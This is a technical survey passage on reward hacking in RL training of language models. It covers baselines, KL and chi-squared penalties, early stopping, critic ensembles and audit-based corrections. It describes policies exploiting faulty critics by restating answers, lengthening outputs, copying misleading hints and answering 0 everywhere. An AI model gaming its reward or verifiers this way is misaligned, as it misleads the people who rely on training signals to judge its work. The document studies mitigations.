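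Subtracting the group mean didn't remove the length error because each response's offset depends on its own length, so the offsets differ within a group. Dividing by the standard deviation then increased the error's share of the advantage. Suppose two responses to one problem are correct and score 0.8, and two are wrong and score 0.2. Their advantages are ±0.3, which become ±1 after dividing by the standard deviation of 0.3. On a second problem, all four responses are correct, but the offsets give the two longer ones 0.95 and the two shorter ones 0.85. Their advantages are only ±0.05, but the standard deviation is also 0.05, so they become ±1 too. Training therefore rewards length on the second problem as strongly as correctness on the first.

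Other studies find similar problems with this division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that a lower bound on the noise in a problem's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when a preference reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that subtracting the group's mean leaves the gradient approximately unbiased, while dividing by the standard deviation pushes a policy that predicts uncertain outcomes toward overconfidence.

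### Comparison with a reference response

A baseline can also be the score of a reference response to the same problem, usually one sampled from the starting policy. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five such responses to each prompt before training, then subtracted their average score from the reward of every new response to that prompt.

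The new policy was compared with ordinary PPO on a seven-billion-parameter model, with two independent reward models as judges. One scored the new policy's responses higher 54% of the time on general dialogue, 74% on summaries and 52% on safety-related prompts. The other scored them higher 75% to 77% of the time on all three. The two differ so much on dialogue and safety that the size of the improvement is hard to determine. People, who settled the cases where GPT-4's judgements were inconsistent, also favoured the new method, though only by 37% to 31% on the safety prompts, with the rest tied.

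Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes training robust to errors in the reward model. But the reference score doesn't depend on the new response, so by the proof above it can't change the expected gradient. The improvement probably came from less noise and from changes to the scale of the rewards. They also removed the standard step of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, and found that this helped by itself. If their ordinary PPO runs kept that step, removing it could account for part of the difference.

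Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, make a change that does affect the gradient. Their reward, Preference as Reward (PAR), is

1 / (1 + e^−(s − s_ref)),

where s is the new response's score and s_ref the reference response's. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the judge prefers the new response. The curve is steepest where the scores are equal and flattens out on both sides. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. An overrated response still outranks a correct one with a lower score, but the policy gains very little from making an already extreme score more extreme.

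Fu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the data, using several transformations of the same reward model's scores. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the starting one to produce a win rate, adjusted for response length. The starting policy would score 50% against itself.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
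| Score clipped to within one deviation of its running mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the ceiling rises with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking.

PAR mostly made good performance last longer and did little to raise its peak. It also helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to PPO's critic, which learns poorly from very large rewards. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that RFPO starts from, training on the raw score didn't collapse.

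PAR would probably add little to RFPO, whose critic is frozen and whose cut-off already bounds the reward. Even without the cut-off, two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and over that range the sigmoid is almost a straight line. Fu and colleagues did not test reasoning tasks.

### Does a KL penalty raise the peak?

In the simple model of training described earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is the one at η = 1/β. In the three-response example, a β of 1/7 therefore gives 95.8% accuracy and a β of 1/40 gives 47.8%. Unpenalised training also passes through this policy, so the penalty can't do better than stopping that training at the right moment.

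*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score in PPO runs depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the divergence penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. At a given divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The paper warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

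More recent results are more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned each safeguard separately on chat instructions and on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, and the mathematics figures are accuracies.

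| Task and reward | Policy size | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
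| Mathematics, exact check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The chat results are the best evidence that a penalty can do more than slow training down. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early based on win rate, so the policies trained without a penalty could also be stopped before they declined. But the same language model judged the responses and supplied the preferences for the reward model, so the results measure success by that model's standards. The 1.9% accuracy in mathematics is less informative because it was measured at the end of training, after the policy had collapsed, and the policy's best accuracy may have been much higher. When the reward was an exact check, there were no reward errors for the penalty to guard against, and it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points.

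The path training takes also seems to affect the result, which the simple model can't explain. Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy. In theory, the best policy after i such rounds is the same as the best policy after one round with a penalty of β/i. But on a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter policy trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons, while one trained with a fixed reference won 62.2%. Weakening the penalty for the fixed reference didn't close the gap.

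Their explanation is that overrated responses often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a small change to the policy greatly reduces that reward. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the gradient, which favours flatter regions. It requires a second gradient calculation at slightly altered parameters, but in their mathematics runs this added only about 0.09 seconds to steps in which generating responses took 7.4 seconds. They acknowledge that the method could make matters worse if the learned reward is wrong over a broad, flat region. A critic's bias towards responses of a certain length might be such an error.

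A tuned KL penalty can raise the highest true reward a policy reaches when trained on a learned reward, but not reliably. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the policy still optimises the same faulty reward, only within a smaller region. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty, so its effect on a policy trained against a frozen critic is unknown.

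### What KL divergence misses

A policy can get worse without moving far in KL divergence. If the starting policy chose equally among four solution methods and the new policy always uses one of them, the new policy's divergence from the starting policy is ln 4, or about 1.4. The penalty discourages responses that the starting policy would rarely write, but it doesn't directly discourage dropping the ones it often wrote. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to the new one, would be infinite.

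In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness in mathematics with accurate rewards. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model until its validation accuracy peaked, then continued with different penalties on movement away from that peak. Penalty weights of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline in validation accuracy. A weight of 1 prevented it, but the policy stopped improving. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the reverse divergence. Their remedy, adding a correct response from the earlier policy to each group, requires true labels. Because the rewards were accurate, these runs show that a penalty can also fail to prevent poor generalisation, which is a separate problem from critic error.

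The size of the critic's errors also matters. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward is unbounded and the critic's errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But they expect real errors to depend on the quality of the response, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared divergence instead. For responses to a single problem,

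χ² = E_π[π/π0] − 1,

which is C − 1 in the earlier bound on the critic's average error. Chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly when a formerly rare response becomes common. Between η = 7 and η = 60 in the three-response example, KL divergence rises about sixfold, while χ² rises from 1 to 78.

They prove that this type of penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. To see why, rescale the score s and the true reward r so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, and let ρ be their correlation. Then s = ρr + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e is the part of the score uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average of e by at most √χ², so

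E_π[r] ≥ (E_π[s] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

If ρ is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a rise in the average score of more than 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a rise in true reward. If χ² is 78 instead, the same guarantee requires a rise of more than 5.3 standard deviations. A better critic allows the policy to move further.

In the four realistic settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to its weight. For tasks with many steps, they apply the chi-squared penalty to the situations the policy reaches as well as to its actions.

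*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives less favourable results. It compares three policies in four small grid worlds: a safe policy, one that exploits a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. It checks whether any weight on the penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. In one world, no weight worked in any of ten runs with either kind of divergence. In two others, some weight worked in at most 60% of runs. A penalty can't separate exploitation from real improvement if both move the policy equally far from its starting point.

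### When to stop

Early stopping needs a signal that the true reward has peaked. *Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a toy model to show how much true reward is lost when the learned reward is that signal. In the model, the learned reward is 1 − e^−θ, where θ increases with training, and the true reward is lower by 0.15θ. The true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Stopping when a noisy measurement of the true reward stops improving gives a true reward of 0.560 on average. Using only the learned reward to decide when to stop delays stopping to about step 19 but still gives 0.547.

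Stopping at a plateau works well here because the learned reward flattens soon after the true reward peaks. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that with PAR the win rate was still high when the reward levelled off. But in many of the failed runs described earlier, the learned reward kept climbing while the true reward fell.

Performance can also peak very early in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. When the policy was free to move far from its starting point, performance peaked after about a quarter of the first pass through the data and then declined.

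In the RFPO run whose responses ended up restating their answers, neither the critic's average score nor the policy's entropy showed when to stop training. The entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest a stopping rule based on the number of restatements, but they haven't tested one.

### Smaller updates

PPO usually makes several gradient updates on each batch of rollouts. Li and colleagues found that making only one, averaged over the whole batch, made training much more stable. They reviewed 74 of their runs that had lasted at least 60 steps, and counted a run as failed if its entropy fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times that value. Of the runs with several updates per batch, 23 of 29 failed, compared with 8 of 45 runs with one update. All 25 runs with one update and a batch of 1,024 rollouts were stable.

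Li and colleagues attribute the stability to small steps that average over many rollouts. PPO's clipping can't explain it, because with a single update per batch, the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses, so every probability ratio is exactly 1 and the clip never takes effect.

They acknowledge that the runs also differed in their starting policy, token limit, clipping range and reward. Runs with several updates failed from three different starting policies, and all eight that used the final clipping range failed, so neither starting policy nor clipping range explains the pattern. The reward is harder to rule out because the final calibrated reward was used only in single-update runs with large batches, while all eight single-update failures used smaller batches and other rewards. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of updates from the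 effects of batch size and reward.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether answers are correct. The run whose score fell from 29.2% to 16.2% on AIME 2026 counts as stable by this test. Small updates make each step more reliable, but hundreds of them can still move a policy far towards responses that the critic overrates.

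## Ensembles of critics and penalties for disagreement

Baselines and KL penalties don't correct a critic's mistakes. An ensemble combines the scores of several critics, which is meant to cancel out their mistakes. If the critics were trained in different ways, they should agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where each score is partly a guess. The trainer can then lower the reward wherever they disagree.

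Most of the evidence comes from reward models that predict human preferences. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that were small even then, so they are a better guide to how ensembles fail than to how much ensembles would help today.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The first takes the mean of the scores, the second takes the minimum, and the third takes

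mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five critics give a wrong response scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The variance is 0.092.

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.65 |
| Mean − 2.5 × variance | 0.47 |

This response's mean score would pass a cut-off of 0.52, which is about the same as RFPO's. It would still pass after subtracting a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling. Preference scores have no fixed range, so their variance can be large. But five scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.24, so λ = 0.5 subtracts at most 0.12. Critics that predict probabilities would therefore need a larger λ.

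Taking the minimum of the critics' scores leaves no λ to tune, but the scores must be on a common scale. The saved versions of RFPO's critic scored on different scales, so if a trainer combined their raw scores, the version with the lowest scale would usually set the minimum. Each critic would first need to be calibrated separately.

Taking the lower of two values has a precedent in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and updates those estimates partly from its highest estimate for the next action. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and the overestimate carries into later training. Double Q-learning reduces this problem by using one critic to choose the action and another to value it. TD3, a later algorithm, trains on the lower of two critics' values. If both have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the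 lower value is 0.56σ too low on average, so the method accepts some underestimation to avoid overestimation. However, these agents still receive true rewards, which can correct their critics over time, while a policy trained against frozen critics gets no such correction.

### Why independence matters

Suppose each of five critics has a 5% chance of overrating a bad response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it about 3 times in 10 million (0.05⁵). If they always make the same errors, all five overrate it 5% of the time, so using five critics is no better than using one.

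Even a few shared errors remove most of the protection. If 1% of bad responses fool all five critics for the same reason, the ensemble will accept bad responses at more than 30,000 times the rate it would if the critics' errors were independent. Adding more critics of the same kind won't bring that rate below 1%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect on the mean. If J critics have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

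variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J,

where disagreement is the variance of the critics' scores for one response, on a common scale. The two quantities always add up to σ². With five critics and independent errors, the mean's error has a variance of 0.2σ² and the disagreement is 0.8σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.92σ² and 0.08σ². The ensemble is then almost as unreliable as a single critic, but its members rarely disagree, so a penalty for disagreement has little effect.

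Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the critics share. If all five critics score a response at 0.9, it may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.1 and all five overrate it by 0.8. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a true label.

Different language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The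 panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Mathematical answers are less ambiguous, so judges of mathematics might share fewer errors. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a test of choosing the better response, even though it was much more accurate there.

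### Five reward models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues adapted the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A gold model with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, used the same data and differed only in their random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

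The first tests used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Over-optimisation did not appear with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. The percentages overstate the improvement, because responses chosen with the variance penalty beat those chosen by a single model in only 57% of comparisons with clean labels and 58% with noisy ones.

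Under PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance, whether the labels were clean or noisy. With noisy labels, a single reward model required a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which lowered the final score considerably. The ensembles remained stable with the small penalty when Coste and colleagues extended the noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

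The table shows how often policies trained or selected with an ensemble beat those that used a single reward model, all with noisy labels. The variance penalty uses λ = 0.5.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

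The penalty seems to matter more under PPO, where it added 7 to 8 points, than in best-of-n sampling, where it added 2 to 4. The PPO figures are less certain because they varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model was used for comparison.

As the idea predicts, a variance penalty also limited disagreement among the reward models. In PPO runs with noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was the models' mean score, but only about 20% with the penalty. Without it, the policy drifted toward responses on which the models disagreed.

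This design leaves out an important source of shared error, which is bias in the labels. The gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the only errors in the labels were the random reversals. Human labels may favour long or confident answers, for example, and every reward model trained on them can learn the same preference.

### Errors the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained most of their reward models on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

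Reward models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Varying the pretraining also produced better ensembles. When three-billion-parameter reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. More reward hacking showed up when a separate language model judged the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

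Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than the other rules. They also found several kinds of reward hacking that even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the dialogue data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in the same way.

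Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the line between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. If longer summaries are slightly better in the training data, every reward model may score much longer ones higher still, even though none was trained on summaries that long.

An ensemble of RFPO critics could easily fail in this way. If each critic began as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, the ensemble would be the less varied kind. The critics would also all learn from rollouts in which long responses usually failed, so they might acquire the same length bias. Li and colleagues used a single critic, so they have no evidence on this.

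### Cheaper substitutes

Running five reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as running one. RFPO's reward requires no extra memory or computation, but it would if it used five models.

An ensemble needs fewer computing resources if its members share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes earlier work that put several output layers on one shared model. It also describes a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model, prevented reward hacking better than separate output layers did. Members that share most of their parameters probably share more of their errors too.

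Averaging the reward models' weights reduces the computation further. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averaged their weights to produce one model. Models with the same pretraining tend to stay compatible, so the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as its members are on average. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more models improved results and delayed the eventual collapse in quality, but didn't prevent it.

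Averaging models' weights can work better than averaging their scores when some training labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues found that each model memorised wrong labels in its own way, and that averaging the weights removed much of this memorisation. But the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Weight averaging also requires the models to share pretraining, and differences in pretraining were the source of variety that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. Averaging checkpoints from a single training run worked less well, probably because they were too similar, so the saved versions of RFPO's critic would make a poor substitute for separate runs.

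A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the model's last layer, which turns each response into a list of numbers, e, before computing the score. Their estimate is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum covers the responses in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and b and c are constants. U gets smaller as the training data includes more responses similar to the new one. For example, suppose the last layer has two features, c is 1, and the training data contains 99 responses with only the first feature and one with only the second. A new response with only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with only the second has 0.71b.

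Unlike disagreement, this measure rises on unfamiliar responses even when every reward model would give the same score. But because it measures unfamiliarity rather than error, it doesn't detect a critic's mistakes on common kinds of response. It also fails if the last layer represents a bad response the same way as a good one. Its theoretical justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty based on this last-layer estimate from a seven-billion-parameter reward model, and another with a variance penalty from an ensemble of three three-billion-parameter models. The policy with the last-layer penalty won 64% of comparisons on summaries and lost 26%. On dialogue it won 39.5% and lost 31%. The comparison is fair in that both methods use similar amounts of memory, but part of the difference may come from the larger model's better scores.

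### Tests on judges of correctness

Few experiments have tested ensembles on correctness instead of preference. The most relevant is Rentschler and Roberts's *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K's grade-school math problems without giving the judges the answers. Four language models were asked whether each solution was correct, and the reward was their average log probability of "Yes". One judge was the policy itself, which changed during training, and the other three were frozen models from different families.

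Accuracy improved at first, but with long enough training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. Although the ensemble made the reward smoother, the policy still learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

Rentschler and Roberts didn't try the minimum or a variance penalty, but averaging logarithms is already fairly pessimistic. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. A single very low probability should therefore have reduced the policy's reward a lot. The collapse suggests that the judges seldom gave such low probabilities, in which case a variance penalty might not have helped much either.

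Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on GSM8K using best-of-n sampling. A model that was right only 3% of the time wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. The best single judge picked a correct solution for 9 problems, the mean of the five for 12, and the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each. The ensemble's advantage over a single judge, averaged over the choice of judge, was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The results favour using several judges but don't show which way of combining their scores is best. A stronger model might make errors that are harder to detect.

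Neither experiment used critics trained on the policy's own labelled rollouts, so whether an ensemble would keep RFPO stable for longer is unknown.

Asking one verifier repeatedly is a weaker safeguard than asking several. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) averages several verdicts from the same verifier on each response, which reduces random variation between verdicts but not mistakes the verifier makes every time. To address those mistakes, it adds labelled examples and a penalty on overly generous verdicts.

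Agreement is even less informative if the policy can produce it directly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on science questions and rewarded for matching its own majority answer. It learned to answer 0 to every question, even when its reasoning had reached the right answer.

### The cost of pessimism

A penalty for disagreement also lowers the reward for correct responses that are unfamiliar to the critics, such as a proof that uses an unusual method. Suppose a critic accepts 5% of bad responses and rejects 10% of routine correct ones and 30% of unusual correct ones. The table shows the results for five such critics with independent errors. The median clears a cut-off whenever at least three of the five scores do.

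| Rule | Bad responses accepted | Routine correct responses rejected | Unusual correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Median of five | 0.1% | 1% | 16% |
| Minimum of five | 0.00003% | 41% | 83% |

The minimum almost eliminates accepted errors, but it rejects most of the unusual correct responses, so training would push the policy toward the usual methods. The median accepts more errors than the minimum but still reduces both kinds of mistake. If the critics all made the same errors, all three rows would be identical.

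Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each response separately is unnecessarily pessimistic. Suppose one critic scores two responses at 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. Taking the minimum for each response gives an average of 0.3, although both critics give the pair an average of 0.6. Their method, AdvPO, instead uses the single plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, which they prove is less conservative than penalising each response.

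In the paper's experiments, AdvPO beat a per-response penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate by 67% to 30% on summaries and by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue, with the rest tied. Less pessimism may not explain the whole difference, because AdvPO also compares the policy with good reference responses. On summaries, the full method beat a version without those references by 74% to 17%.

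## Keeping some true labels in training

An ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its critics share. Moya and colleagues prove a broader limit that covers everything a trainer records during training, and they show how a small number of true labels overcomes it.

### What training records can't reveal

Suppose a faulty verifier accepts both 408 and 418 as answers to 17 × 24, and the policy writes each about half the time. The training record contains every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient. If 418 were the right answer and 408 the wrong one, the record would be the same, because the verifier's verdicts determine the rewards and the rewards determine the updates. A program that reads only this record must reach the same conclusion about which answer is right in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

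Moya and colleagues draw three results from this argument. First, an alarm for accepted errors goes off equally often whether or not there are any. Second, knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find them, because for any method and any accepted response, the method mislabels that response at least half the time in some case consistent with the record. Third, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, since making 418 less likely is an improvement in one case and a loss in the other.

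The proofs assume a fixed verifier, a fixed distribution of problems, a reward of 1 or 0, and a verifier that accepts every correct response. Dropping the last assumption doesn't weaken the limits, because it only adds cases that the record can't separate. The strongest assumption is that any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong is possible. In practice, people can rule out some divisions because they know something about the task. Anyone who can multiply can reject 418, and anyone can see that a lone opening brace isn't a solution. A monitor may therefore work well on a particular task, but only by using knowledge that isn't in the record, and for a research-level proof perhaps nobody has that knowledge.

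The same reasoning applies to RFPO's frozen critic, since nothing recorded during label-free training depends on which of the accepted responses are correct. It also applies to penalties on the policy's movement, which limit how much the probability of accepted errors can change but not whether it rises or falls. If the KL divergence from the starting policy is K, that probability can have changed by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02 and 50 points at K = 0.5. Gradient regularisation has no effect if the verifier accepts everything, because the gradient of the reward is then zero and so is the correction, however many responses are wrong.

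It takes few true labels to detect that wrong responses are being accepted. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, checking 59 of them at random finds at least one error 95% of the time. In RFPO's label-free runs, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong probably rose from about 6% to about 14%. Checking 200 rewarded responses at the start and 200 at the end would measure that rise with a standard error of three percentage points.

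### Correcting updates with audits

An audit obtains the true label of a sampled response during training. Moya and colleagues audit accepted responses and use the results to change the update. Ordinary training follows g, the gradient of the acceptance rate. The simplest correction follows g − λh instead, where h is the gradient of the probability of accepted errors and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the same parameters control every response, making these errors less likely may also make correct responses less likely.

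Their preferred version, projected audit correction, first removes the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.

The update is then g − λh⊥. At the current policy, this correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1). The gradient for correct responses is g − h = (1, −1). The table shows how fast each probability changes when λ is 3.

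| Update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Simple correction | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Projected correction | +4 | −1 | +5 |

The projected correction reduces accepted errors when λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than h · g, which here requires λ > 2. It can't help if h⊥ is zero, as in the earlier example of a policy that can adjust only how confident its writing sounds. Every change to that policy also changes acceptance, so the projection removes the whole correction.

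The theorem also bounds how large the share of accepted responses that are wrong can be at each point over a stretch of training. If the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, and the correction stays strong enough throughout, the bound shrinks exponentially towards a floor. Doubling λ halves the floor if the pressure towards errors stays the same.

Auditing every accepted response would require the labels that the critic is meant to replace, so the trainer can audit each one with probability ρ and divide the contribution of each audited response by ρ. If ρ is 0.25, each error that an audit finds counts four times. The estimate of h is then right on average, but noisier than if every accepted response were audited.

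Moya and colleagues tested both corrections on the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the policy could satisfy the verifier by copying a misleading hint. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
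| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run with the projected correction, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection helped mainly at the start. Under full auditing, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. The simple correction was slightly more accurate by the end, however, so the labels mattered much more than the projection.

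This test was favourable because nearly all the errors probably came from one habit, copying the hint, so a few dozen labels were enough to identify it. A critic's errors on real mathematics would be more varied. The researchers also scaled each correction to be at least as large as GRPO's own step, which gave the audits as much influence as the verifier even when labels were scarce.

Random selection also matters. In a simulated task with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed subset of the accepted responses instead of drawing a new sample each time. When the subset covered only a small share of the accepted errors, errors were still common at the end of training. Their guarantee for partial audits also excludes any accepted response with no chance of being audited.

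### Replacing scores or correcting them

A trainer with a critic can also put the labels directly into the reward. Suppose a random fraction p of rollouts gets a true label r, and the critic gives every rollout a reward s. RFPO has an option that replaces the critic's reward with the label whenever there is one. The expected reward for a response is then

pr + (1 − p)s = r + (1 − p)(s − r),

so replacement shrinks the critic's expected error by the factor 1 − p. The alternative is to keep the critic's reward everywhere and add a correction of (r − s)/p on the labelled rollouts. Since a rollout has a label with probability p, the expected reward is

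s + p · (r − s)/p = r,

and the error disappears on average. The table applies both methods to a wrong response that the critic scores at 1, with p = 0.5.

| Method | Reward with a label | Reward without a label | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added correction | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the bias adds a variance of (s − r)²(1 − p)/p, which grows quickly as labels become scarce. With p = 0.1, the same wrong response gets a reward of −9 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, a standard deviation of 3. With p = 0.01, it gets −99 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging over about 9,900 similar rollouts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1. The simple audit correction with λ = 1 is this second method applied only to accepted responses. Applying it to a random sample of all rollouts would also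 correct the critic's false rejections.

Any cut-off has to come before the correction, because applying it afterwards would turn −9 into 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would also shrink the rewards in groups that contain large corrections, so the average would no longer be exactly right.

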